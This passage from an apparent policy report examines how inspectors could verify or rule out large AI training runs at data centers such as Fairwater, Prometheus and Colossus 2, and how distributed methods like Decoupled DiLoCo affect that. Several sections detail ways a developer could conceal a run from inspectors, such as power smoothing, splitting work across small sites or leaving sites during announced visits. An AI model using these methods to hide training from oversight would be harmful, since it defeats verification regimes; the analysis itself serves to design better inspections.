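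Access granted by Microsoft alone wouldn't be enough either. Microsoft can show inspectors the racks, the power supply, the network and the list of chips assigned to each customer. But it may not be able to read or explain what OpenAI runs on them, and it has no authority over the machines in Abilene. Verifying that OpenAI isn't carrying out a particular kind of training would need cooperation from OpenAI, Microsoft and every other company that supplies OpenAI with chips.

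The division does help inspectors in one way, by creating two sets of records. If, for example, Microsoft's accounts show that OpenAI had 75,000 GPUs for three weeks, or 37.8 million GPU-hours, OpenAI's training logs should account for the same total. To hide a run, OpenAI would have to disguise it as other work in its logs or persuade Microsoft to falsify its accounts as well. This check is not available when Microsoft trains its own models in its own buildings.

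### Smoothing the power

A large synchronous run strains the electricity grid because all its chips speed up and slow down together. Epoch AI notes that the swings in a large cluster's power use can reach hundreds of megawatts. Microsoft lists three remedies developed with industry partners. Software gives the chips extra work when activity falls, the GPUs enforce limits on their own power, and energy storage at the site absorbs some of the remaining swings.

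All three weaken the signal that inspectors would look for from outside. Smoothing is meant to flatten the cycle of high and low power that Kimpson, Baker and Graham's detector follows, at least in the power the site draws from the grid. A faint rhythm might survive that a sensitive meter could detect, but a steady reading at the site boundary would no longer be good evidence that no training is happening inside. The smoothing equipment itself wouldn't be suspicious either, since an honest operator has good reason to install it.

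Of the three remedies, moving the meter helps only with energy storage, which changes what the grid supplies but not what the racks consume. A meter between the storage and the racks would still record the power swings. Moving it doesn't help with the extra work or the power limits, because those change what the chips draw. Extra work could even fill in the brief dip that Gargiulo and Kulp's probe mainly used to detect training.

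The extra work also complicates the accounts of chip time and energy, because it uses both without contributing to any declared job. An operator could therefore pass off hidden training as smoothing. Inspectors would need a copy of the smoothing program and would have to re-run samples of its work to confirm that the chips were doing nothing else.

Other features of these sites help inspectors. Araujo and colleagues mention that operators have to start large training jobs slowly to avoid destabilizing the grid. If power rose slowly at Atlanta and Wisconsin at the same time, inspectors would have good reason to ask whether the sites had started a job together. Atlanta also has no on-site generators for its GPUs, because Microsoft considers the local grid reliable enough without them. The utility's meter should therefore capture all the energy the GPUs use over a month, even if storage blurs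 the second-to-second readings. At a site with its own power plant, inspectors would have to meter the plant as well.

### Epoch AI's design for 23 sites

Fairwater's two sites are a small network compared with the one Epoch AI designed on paper in 2025 to test how far synchronous training could spread. In the design, 4,800 kilometers of fiber connect data centers beside 23 gas power plants in a ring. The data centers hold about 3.7 million GPUs in 51,000 racks. At 30 percent utilization, they would do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as much as the largest training run known at the time.

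Epoch AI required each exchange of gradients to take at most 5 percent of the step's computation time, so that distance would add no more than five days to the run. At the planned 6,000 terabits per second, sending the gradient takes about 190 milliseconds and the light delay adds 24, for a total of about 214 milliseconds, within the limit of 250. The calculation pessimistically assumes that the chips wait during the whole exchange, but developers can overlap much of it with computation.

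The network turns out to be cheap next to everything else:

| Item | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Fiber, including burying it | $290 million |
| Network switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Data center construction | $90 billion |
| Racks of chips | $150 billion |

The estimate does not list optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Each channel in the design carries 800 gigabits per second, so each link needs 7,500 transceivers at each end, and a ring of 23 links needs 345,000. At a hypothetical $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, more than eight times the estimate for the entire network. That would be about 1.4 percent of the cost of the buildings and racks, so Epoch AI's conclusion that the network is affordable would still hold.

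The power supply looks less certain, because the 23 plants have 10.03 gigawatts of spare capacity in total, which leaves almost no margin for a ten-gigawatt run. Epoch AI itself thinks these particular plants are unlikely to be able to supply that much. Many of them have spare capacity because they run mainly when demand peaks, and at those times the data centers would have to use less power. In a synchronous run, a site that slows down delays all the others unless the software quickly gives it a smaller share of the batch.

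The step time is uncertain too. Epoch AI extrapolated from published research to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, about 17 times the largest batch that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. If the largest useful batch is half that size, each step lasts about 2.4 seconds, and a quarter-second exchange lengthens the run by as much as 10 percent instead of 5.

Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 run casts doubt on the assumed speed. Its main phase took about 510 hours, according to an estimate in the technical notes *MAI-1*. That works out to around 0.4 quadrillion useful operations per second per GPU, while Epoch AI assumes 1.5 quadrillion from the same kind of chip. At Microsoft's pace, the 23-site run would take about a year. However, slower computing reduces the demands on the network, because each step leaves more time for the exchange.

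Epoch AI also lists practical drawbacks of such a network: more links can fail, the software is more complicated, and many local authorities must issue permits. It expects companies to prefer large campuses while they can get enough power for them, as Meta has done with Prometheus, and to use networks of sites for training runs above ten gigawatts.

Spreading a run across a network on this scale wouldn't hide it from inspectors. Even the smallest of the 23 sites would have about 110,000 GPUs and do roughly 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP during the run, 15 times California's threshold. Inspectors with good records from any one site could prove the presence claim. Epoch AI considered spreading the work over a thousand sites or more and saw little benefit, "except perhaps for concealing them".

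A cheater would not need a thousand sites, though, because a run just over the threshold takes 1/500 as much compute as Epoch AI's. At the speed Epoch AI assumes, 107 racks could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Spread over 23 sites, they would come to about five racks and less than one megawatt per site. At the pace of MAI-Base-1, each site would need about 17 racks and a little over three megawatts. Either would fit in a small part of an ordinary commercial data center. The network connection might attract more attention than the racks. Exchanging a trillion-parameter gradient at every ten-second step would take more than a terabit per second, and a customer with five racks would struggle to explain why it needed that much. Low-communication training would need less bandwidth, which would be much easier to explain.

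## Meta's Prometheus: many buildings on one campus

Meta's recent models are evidence that frontier training can still fit on a single site, though networks like Fairwater can give the opposite impression. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase of Prometheus, a group of linked buildings in New Albany, Ohio. The models include Muse Wonder, which Meta presents as a frontier model. Inspectors might have been able to follow the main training run from start to finish if they had access to the whole campus, but with access to only one building they would have had much the same trouble as at one of Google's data centers.

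### Buildings, tents and useful training time

Two years ago, the New Albany site was an ordinary data center handling web traffic. Prometheus now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in traditional data centers, newer buildings designed for AI, and weatherproof tents that Meta calls rapid deployment structures. Miles of fiber connect the buildings and tents. Meta describes Prometheus as "functioning as a single machine" and plans to expand it to about one million GPUs.

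Epoch AI measures such sites in H100-equivalents, the combined peak 8-bit speed of all the chips divided by that of one Nvidia H100 (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts the campus at 536,000 H100-equivalents on August 31, 2026, with 471 megawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI's overview of data centers now lists 770,000 H100-equivalents and 676 megawatts, but those numbers match an October projection based mainly on the construction schedules of two gas plants.

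Meta reports more than 85 percent "goodput" for Muse Wonder's pre-training runs and more than 90 percent for its reinforcement learning runs. Goodput is roughly the share of time a job spends making useful progress. Interruptions came about once per 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop or slow down about every 28 minutes. If power meters in several buildings recorded pauses at the same times, inspectors could link the buildings to one synchronous run without having to order a pause.

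Muse Wonder may not have used every GPU on the campus. Prometheus has two generations of Nvidia hardware, with a third on the way, and Meta has reason to keep a synchronous run on chips of one kind. Meta may also have done experiments or other supporting work elsewhere.

### Inside one tent

Inspectors allowed into only one of Meta's tents would have access to roughly 5 percent of the campus's estimated computing capacity in August. Epoch AI's estimate for the campus rose by 117,000 H100-equivalents when four tents started up, so each holds about 29,000. A run using all of Prometheus at 40 percent utilization would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about five and a half days. In that time, one tent would contribute about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

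These inspectors could learn less about the model than inspectors at one of several distant sites. Distant sites usually each hold a full copy of the model, but buildings on a campus are close enough to split one copy between them. Splitting every layer of a 100-layer model between buildings 10 kilometers apart would add only about 10 milliseconds of delay to each training step, compared with almost five seconds over 4,800 kilometers. The inspectors might therefore find only some of the model's parameters and be unable to work out its size.

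However, the other buildings used in the training run would be a short drive away, but whether the inspectors could visit them would depend on how their agreement defined the site.

### Where the site ends

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The buildings don't need to share a network. This definition is sensible for counting capacity, but inspectors are looking for a training run, and chips can take part in the same run only if they can exchange data.

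A shared network is therefore the most useful criterion, and under it Prometheus counts as one site. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence Leadership Compute Talent and Data* describes Meta as connecting all the Prometheus locations through one very fast "backend" network, which carries traffic between chips during training. This is an outside analysis, but it fits Meta's own description. However, the criterion doesn't limit how far apart the buildings can be. Fairwater's buildings in Wisconsin and Georgia also share a network, and no inspector could visit both as a single site.

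The data center company QTS owns one of the buildings at Prometheus, and another company, Vantage, has three more planned or under construction. An agreement covering only Meta's own property would leave out these buildings, even though Epoch AI lists Meta as the owner and user of the chips. It makes more sense to decide which buildings to cover by who uses the chips than by who operates the buildings. As at Fairwater, inspectors may also need the building owners' permission to enter.

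Drawing the site boundary by power supply would split the campus into several sites. One gas plant, Socrates South, serves a set of six tents, and Socrates North is meant to serve another six. A third set still needs a plant, which Epoch AI expects in 2028. The first six buildings were running while Socrates South was still under construction, so they presumably draw on the grid. Power data is more useful for checking a list of buildings than for drawing the boundary. On August 31, infrared video from a drone showed heat from the roof vents of four of the six tents beside Socrates South, while the plant's turbines ran at about 69 percent of capacity. Both observations suggest that about four tents were running, but neither shows what the chips were computing.

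A perimeter would be a misleading boundary at Prometheus, although it is the easiest to see. The buildings stretch the full length of a business park, so a line around all of them could include unrelated companies. Google has an AI cluster across the road, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. A line around only the land Meta owns would exclude the buildings it rents.

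For inspections, a site could mean all the AI chips within about 10 kilometers that share a training network or that the same developer uses, whoever owns the buildings. Without the second condition, an operator could exclude a building by disconnecting it from the network the day before a visit and reconnecting it afterward. The site should also include the rooms where the network cables meet and the power plants that serve the chips. Any data cable leaving the site should have a declared destination. Under this definition, all of Prometheus is one site, Google's cluster is another, and Fairwater is at least two.

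An agreement should state this as a rule instead of attaching a list of buildings, because the list would soon be out of date. Meta's tents take three months to build, according to *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Morales, 2026). The four new tents increased the computing power of Prometheus by 28 percent between May and the end of August.

### Colossus 2

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has concentrated even more computing power at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's latest estimate is 1,246 megawatts for computing equipment and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, the most of any known AI data center. Its August estimate was 946 megawatts. These numbers are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that range is roughly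 890 to 1,740 megawatts.

The boundary is harder to draw here. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, where the governor's office has announced an xAI data center in Southaven. Hardiman, in *SpaceXAI could have a lot more data centers this time next year*, counts four of the company's data centers in the region, three of them partly powered by one plant in Southaven. A boundary based on power would treat those three as one site, whether or not they can train a model together.

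Linking existing sites can be difficult enough for a well-funded company to give up. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced Grok models on three facilities at once, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which cites Bloomberg. It ran into delays connecting the older Colossus 1 to two campuses more than 10 miles away, and later rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Distance alone probably didn't cause the delays, since the report also mentions aging network equipment and mismatched chips. Google appears to have linked sites over similar distances with equipment designed for the purpose.

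SpaceXAI then trained at one site. Elon Musk explained the rental by saying that the company "had already moved training to Colossus 2", as quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. But the coding company Cursor also did part of its Composer model's training at Colossus 2, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as another user. Inspectors who found one permitted run on a campus this size would still have to account for everything else on it. With one million H100-equivalents, a company could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

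### How much of the compute has to be on the campus

If nearly all of a developer's chips are on one campus, clearing that campus says a good deal about the absence claim, because the chips elsewhere are too few for a frontier run. How few depends on the threshold and on the period the inspectors want to cover. The campus's share of the developer's total compute has to be greater than

1 − threshold ÷ (total chips × peak speed × utilization × time)

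Suppose a developer has one million H100-equivalents and inspectors want to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days. At 40 percent utilization, one H100 does about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, so the run would need about 29,000 of them. Inspecting the campus alone can rule out the run only if the campus holds more than 97 percent of the developer's compute. If it held 90 percent, the 100,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere could finish the run in about 29 days.

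The required share falls as the threshold rises, and it rises with the developer's total:

| Run to rule out, over 100 days | H100-equivalents needed | Share required if the developer has 1 million | Share required if the developer has 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 97% | 98.5% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 146,000 | 85% | 93% |
| 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 585,000 | 41% | 71% |

The training run in the middle row is about the size of Grok 4's, the largest in the Epoch AI data reproduced in *Power & grid demand*. Longer periods make the condition stricter because, over 200 days, half as many chips outside the campus would be enough for the same run.

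Prometheus falls far short of Meta's total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops Meta's frontier models, used 996,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 606,000 to 1,638,000. Prometheus had about 419,000 in mid-January. Even if the lab used every chip there, that would be 42 percent of the median estimate, or 26 to 69 percent across the interval. At the median, the 577,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere could do a 10²⁶ run in about five days. The total also includes Meta's many other chips, which it could lend to the lab, and the computing power it rents from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

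SpaceXAI comes closer to having all its computing power at one site. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 276,000 H100-equivalents, and its *xAI QTS Atlanta* lists 11,000 at a small site in Georgia. Colossus 2 has about 84 percent of the total for the three sites, up from roughly half in January. Inspecting Colossus 2 alone would still not be enough, because the chips at the other two sites could do a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about ten days.

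The result changes if Colossus 1 really is running only Anthropic's workloads. SpaceXAI would then have 11,000 H100-equivalents outside Colossus 2, or 0.7 percent of its total. Those chips couldn't reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at full 16-bit speed, though they could at full 8-bit speed. So if SpaceXAI had no other chips, inspectors who cleared Colossus 2 and confirmed that Colossus 1 was running only Anthropic's workloads would have a strong case that SpaceXAI had no such run under way. They would have learned little about Anthropic, which rents chips from several companies.

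Clearing a campus this large is itself difficult. Any work there that inspectors can't explain counts against the same allowance of 29,000 H100-equivalents, and unexplained work on 2 percent of Colossus 2 would use up the whole allowance. At Prometheus, more than 11 percent of the chips have either failed or are idle as spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), citing The Register. Inspectors would have to confirm that those chips really are idle.

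The total also has to be known more precisely than outside estimates allow. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives SpaceX's own figure of 1.7 gigawatts for the end of September, while Epoch AI's latest estimates for the three sites add up to 1.6 gigawatts. The two figures may measure different things, so the gap doesn't prove that a site is missing. But at Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, the 100-megawatt difference would support about 118,000 H100-equivalents, four times the allowance. The allowance would need only about 26 megawatts, roughly the size of one Prometheus tent, and Epoch AI generally tracks only sites planned to reach about 100 megawatts. Inspectors would need a reliable inventory of chips and sites before they could use the share argument.

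Computing power may not stay concentrated at single sites, either. The record for the most computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, but training runs are growing too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, more than the 1.8 million Epoch AI expects at Colossus 2 in early 2027. The planned Fairwater campus in Wisconsin might be large enough for such a run by 2028.

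SpaceX is adding capacity in several places. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports on expansion near Memphis, and *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) counts 3.6 gigawatts under construction at existing and new sites. Meta plans to spread AI work over regions hundreds of kilometers apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. If it does, inspectors with full access to the New Albany campus may still see only part of a training run.

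## Google's Decoupled DiLoCo: training that continues when a site drops out

In Google's Gemini runs, the copies of the model waited for one another at every step, so a failure in one place held up all of them until the software worked around it. Google researchers introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) in 2023 to save bandwidth between data centers, and it also avoids most of this waiting. Decoupled DiLoCo, the version they published in April 2026, also lets the other sites keep training when one drops out. This helps companies whose hardware often fails, but it means a regulator can't count on stopping a run by closing one of its sites.

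### The outer update

DiLoCo starts out like data parallelism, but each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, using an ordinary optimizer, instead of averaging gradients with the other sites at every step. Each site then calculates how much each parameter has changed since the last exchange and sends those differences to the others.

Let θ be the parameters that all *M* sites started from, and θ₁ to θ_M the parameters they ended up with. The average difference is

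Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ *M*

A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, then treats Δ as if it were a gradient. If it simply subtracted Δ from θ, the result would be the average of the sites' parameters. For example, if a parameter starts at 2.0 and four sites move it to 1.7, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.9, the average difference is 0.2 and the new value is 1.8. The DiLoCo researchers got much better models by adding Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total *v* of past differences and moves further in directions where successive rounds agree:

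*v*_new = *b* × *v* + Δ

θ_new = θ − *a* × (Δ + *b* × *v*_new)

Here *a* sets the size of the move, and *b*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old differences fade. All sites then continue from θ_new.

Unlike ordinary data parallelism, DiLoCo produces a different model than one big machine would, and possibly a worse one, because the sites compute most of their gradients from parameters that have drifted apart. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments went as far as 500 local steps with only a small loss of performance, which cut traffic by a factor of 500. The company Prime Intellect later built an open version and used it to train a model across three countries on two continents, with 90 to 95 percent compute utilization.

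The original method sends all the differences at once. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing, a pattern that would be easy to see on a traffic meter. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while training continues. In Google's 2026 experiments, the software exchanged one of 24 fragments at each step, so it exchanged each fragment once every 24 steps, and each exchange had two steps to finish. The researchers made most of the fragments about equal in size. These measures reduce the peak capacity the links need, and an inspector has to interpret a low, steady flow of data instead of bursts.

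### Learners and the synchronizer

Streaming DiLoCo still made every site wait for the slowest one. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. The developer divides the chips into learners, each with a full copy of the model, and a separate program called the synchronizer combines their work.

Each learner trains at its own speed. After every step, it reports to the synchronizer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due for an exchange, the synchronizer waits only until a minimum number of learners have reported. It collects the fragment from only those learners, applies the outer update and sends the result to all learners. A learner that receives the new fragment overwrites its own version and continues training.

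The minimum was one learner in most of the experiments. Taking only the fastest learner's work would waste what the others had done, so the synchronizer uses any spare time before the exchange has to finish as a grace period in which more learners can report. It then weights each learner by

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

A learner that has lost half its chips but takes steps at the normal pace processes half as many tokens per step, so it counts for a quarter as much as a healthy one.

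A learner that drops out briefly can resume with slightly outdated parameters and catch up as new fragments arrive. After a long absence, it copies the model and the optimizer's working data from another learner. The same procedure can add a new learner to the run. The other learners don't have to stop in either case.

### The experiments

Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo over actual long-distance links by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the capacity between regions was 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that existing connections between data centers can generally provide this. The run went about as fast as the same run with all eight learners in one data center. Conventional data parallelism over the same links was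 more than 20 times slower. The team calls this last comparison "somewhat contrived" because anyone planning a conventional run at scale would reserve more bandwidth, but the result for Decoupled DiLoCo doesn't depend on it.

The paper reports only the speed of that run. The accuracy figures Google published alongside it are for Gemma 4 models, which averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, against 64.4 percent with the conventional method. These averages are close to those in the paper for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

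The bandwidth figures come from a simulation of the 5-billion-parameter model. With eight data centers and one-second steps, conventional training needed 198 gigabits per second to keep its chips computing 95 percent of the time, and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84. Part of the difference comes from compression, because the lower figure assumes that the sites send each value in 4 bits instead of 16. At 16 bits, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second, one-sixtieth of what conventional training needed.

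A frontier model with a trillion parameters would be 200 times larger. If each step took ten seconds instead of one, the same scheme would need about 17 gigabits per second. That is more than the links in Google's test could carry, but only about 2 percent of one 800-gigabit channel like those in Epoch AI's design for 23 sites.

The team also simulated hardware failures. About a thousand real chips did the training, while a program set when chips in a much larger simulated cluster would fail and removed the corresponding share of the work. The table shows the share of the simulated cluster's time spent on useful training, assuming each chip fails once a year on average.

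| Simulated chips | Conventional, stops for every failure | Conventional, shrinks around failures | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

In its announcement, Google compares 88 percent with 27 percent, the figure for a conventional system that cannot keep training with fewer chips. Google already had a system that could continue on fewer chips when it trained Gemini 2.5, so 58 percent is the fairer baseline.

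Even that comparison depends on a high failure rate. In the simulation, each chip fails once a year, so one of the 1.2 million chips fails every 26 seconds. Meta reported one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours at Prometheus, or about one per GPU every 5.4 years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 220,000 do in the simulation. The table suggests the conventional system would then spend 80 to 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 96 to 98 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo. Meta's chips and software are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the advantage is a good reason to adopt the method, though not an overwhelming one.

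In another experiment that matters for inspections, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v5p. The slowest learners ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team added random variation in speed. When the synchronizer waited for all eight learners, the cluster did useful work 84 percent of the time. When it waited for only one, with no grace period, this rose to 100 percent, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace period brought the score back to 37.0 without reducing the time spent on useful work.

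The other experiment simulated computing capacity that is free only at certain hours, such as at night. Four learners trained throughout, and up to twelve others joined and left. With all twelve joining during the free hours, the run took 62 percent as long as with the four alone, for the same total compute, compared with 80 percent for conventional training with the same extra chips.

In its own write-up, another company, Core Automation, described a run in November 2026 that used clusters about 9,000 miles apart. Light takes at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far through fiber. That would be a serious delay for a method that has to stop and wait at every step, but it hardly matters when an exchange has several seconds to finish in the background. An inspector therefore can't rule out that two clusters are working together just because they are on different continents.

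### How far this is from a frontier run

Google's largest test of model quality was small. Training 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes

6 × 5 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 3 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 1/300 of the EU threshold and 1/17,000 of the compute used for Grok 4. The newsletter Data Center Richness expects methods like this to supplement large purpose-built clusters, not replace them.

It isn't clear whether the quality will hold up at larger scales. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team compared its method with conventional training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. On text, its method was 0.7 points behind at the smallest size and 0.2 to 0.3 points ahead at the other two. On images, it was behind at all three sizes, by 0.8 to 2.1 points. The team concludes that the two methods match. At 2 billion parameters, its method overtook conventional training when both were trained on more text.

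An earlier result was less favorable. Epoch AI, citing a 2025 study of how DiLoCo scales, reports that going from one group of chips to eight lowers performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Google's newer version merges the learners' work differently, which may have removed some of this loss, but the tests could also have missed it. For the 2-billion-parameter model, ten times as much training text raised the average text score by about 7 points, so a loss equivalent to a factor of 1.5 would lower the score by only about 1 point, which is hard to distinguish from chance on these benchmarks.

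Training across more sites can also give worse results. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested up to 128 groups of chips on small models and found that every low-communication method it tried got worse relative to conventional training as the number of groups grew. Google's results were flat from two to eight learners and slightly worse at sixteen. Epoch AI estimates by simple extrapolation that a run on 10,000 groups would need about six times the compute. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.8 for twenty sites. That 80 percent increase is well above Scher and Thiergart's illustrative figure of 30 percent extra for keeping a run secret, but a government that wanted the model badly enough might accept it.

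The sites also seem to be limited in how long they can train alone. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), increasing the number of local steps to 1,000 had little effect on a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably worsened results at 600 million and 1.5 billion. At 100 steps, the low-communication methods all performed about the same. If the pattern holds for larger models, sites training them will have to exchange updates fairly often.

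Developers also can't compress the updates as much as they like. In Google's tests, going from 16 bits per value to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09 percent, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) reports simulations in which a 70-million-parameter model could train with a single bit early on, while a tiny model trained until it stopped improving needed about five. Nobody seems to have measured how many bits a large language model needs late in training.

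At the end of 2025, training runs by groups that pool other people's computers over the ordinary internet were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. Epoch AI doesn't expect these groups to catch up this decade, mainly because it thinks they will struggle to gather enough chips. It considers the training itself technically feasible at frontier scale. A large AI developer already has the chips, so the forecast is little reassurance about a company or government that secretly spreads a run over its own data centers.

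### Closing a site, or emptying it for a day

If inspectors discover and close one of eight equal sites halfway through a 100-day run, the other seven need about 57 more days to finish the work instead of 50, a delay of about a week. Inspectors can seize a nearly current copy of the model at the closed site, which may be very good evidence for the presence claim, but every other site also has a copy. An order to stop the run therefore has to apply to the developer at every site, and someone has to check that the other sites have stopped training.

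The developer could also replace the lost site. Under Google's procedure, the new learner has to receive data totaling about three times the size of the model within 24 steps. For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each and ten-second steps, that takes 200 gigabits per second for four minutes, about twelve times the normal traffic. A developer with only slow links would have to relax the time limit or let the other learners wait. A sudden transfer of that size to a previously quiet site would be worth asking about.

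Decoupled DiLoCo makes announced visits easier to evade. A Gemini-style system could already drop some chips and take them back later, but Decoupled DiLoCo is built to handle the loss and return of whole learners. If each of the eight sites left the 100-day run for one day to prepare for its own inspection, the run would lose eight site-days out of 800, or 1 percent of its compute. The absences might also harm the model somewhat, though each site would miss much less than in Reddy's simulations with a very small model. In those simulations, sites that missed 10 percent of the exchanges raised the final error by 2 to 4 percent, and missing 21 to 25 percent of them in long stretches raised it by about 16 percent.

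A site could also take part in training only at night, as in Google's experiment with part-time capacity. Inspectors who came during working hours would find its chips being used to answer users' questions, with nothing staged for the visit.

Some of the tests that could connect the sites of a synchronous run don't work with Decoupled DiLoCo. If inspectors order a pause at one site, power use at the others won't change. The learners also don't take their steps at the same moments, so comparing the rhythm of power use across sites would reveal much less. Training within each learner is still synchronous, so a good power sensor could identify training at any one site.

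Repeating a training step on trusted chips would expose outside input in a Gemini-style run. It also works on Google's current setup, because a new fragment arrives from the synchronizer at almost every step. It could easily fail on the original DiLoCo, where a site trains alone for 500 steps between exchanges. A step chosen at random would nearly always give the same result when repeated, because the site did compute it alone. Inspectors would have to repeat a stretch of training long enough to include an exchange.

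Inspectors also need to check more kinds of hardware. A training run can combine different generations of chips, so a site full of older chips might be contributing to a frontier model even if nobody would train such a model on those chips alone.

### The synchronizer and its records

The synchronizer is the obvious place to look for proof of the whole run. It keeps the shared parameters and, in Google's system, a log detailed enough to replay the training exactly. The log records how many tokens each learner processed, when learners failed or returned, and which messages passed between them. Inspectors could use the token counts to calculate the total training compute across all sites.

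It could be hard to find, though. It does simple arithmetic that needs no AI chips, so Google runs it on ordinary processors, which a list of AI chips would leave out. Google also splits it into as many parts as there are learners. The bandwidth estimates assume that the data centers pass updates around a ring, which suggests that each data center would have its own part.

In that case, inspectors might learn a lot without leaving the first site. Every learner in Google's system keeps a list of the latest step it has recorded for each of the others. The software uses these lists to save consistent copies of the run and to restore learners after a failure. Anyone with access to one learner's memory could count the entries to find out how many other learners there are. The averaged gradient in a synchronous run would reveal less.

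A developer that wanted to hide the run could remove the list. Under the basic method, a learner needs only its own progress, the overall step count and the address where it sends its updates. Recovering from failures would be somewhat less convenient, and inspectors would be left with only that address, as in a Gemini run with separate control programs.

This kind of training could also work without a synchronizer. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, by Hewa Koneputugodage, combines DiLoCo with "gossip", in which each group of chips exchanges data with only some of the others. Updates still spread through the network over several rounds, but no single computer has to collect them all. Inspectors at one site would find links to a few other sites and would have to trace the network from one site to the next.

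All of these versions still need the exchanges. At 17 gigabits per second, a site training a trillion-parameter model would send about 180 terabytes a day and receive about as much, for as long as it took part in the run. A site that only answered users in text would have to produce around 45 trillion tokens a day to send that much. Backups or video could explain the traffic more plausibly. With 500 steps between exchanges, the daily total would fall to less than 9 terabytes, which would be far easier to explain, but the developer would risk a worse model.

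## Reinforcement learning spread over sites

Developers use reinforcement learning after pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model attempts tasks such as math problems or software repairs, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Most sites may do only the forward pass, the same computation used to serve customers, whereas a site in a DiLoCo run also does the backward pass and the update.

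This stage used to be a small addition to pre-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their computing power. Pre-training fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to an estimated 7 percent in late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5 to 55 percent. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent in pre-training, so the shift in operations is probably smaller. If the SemiAnalysis shares measure chip capacity, post-training in late 2026 does about four times as many operations as pre-training, although its share is about eight times as large.

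A developer could therefore obey a ban on new pre-training runs and still improve its models a great deal. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists scores on the company's own coding test of 36.0 for Kimi K2.5, 61.3 for Composer 2 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4. Some of Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 came from further pre-training on code.

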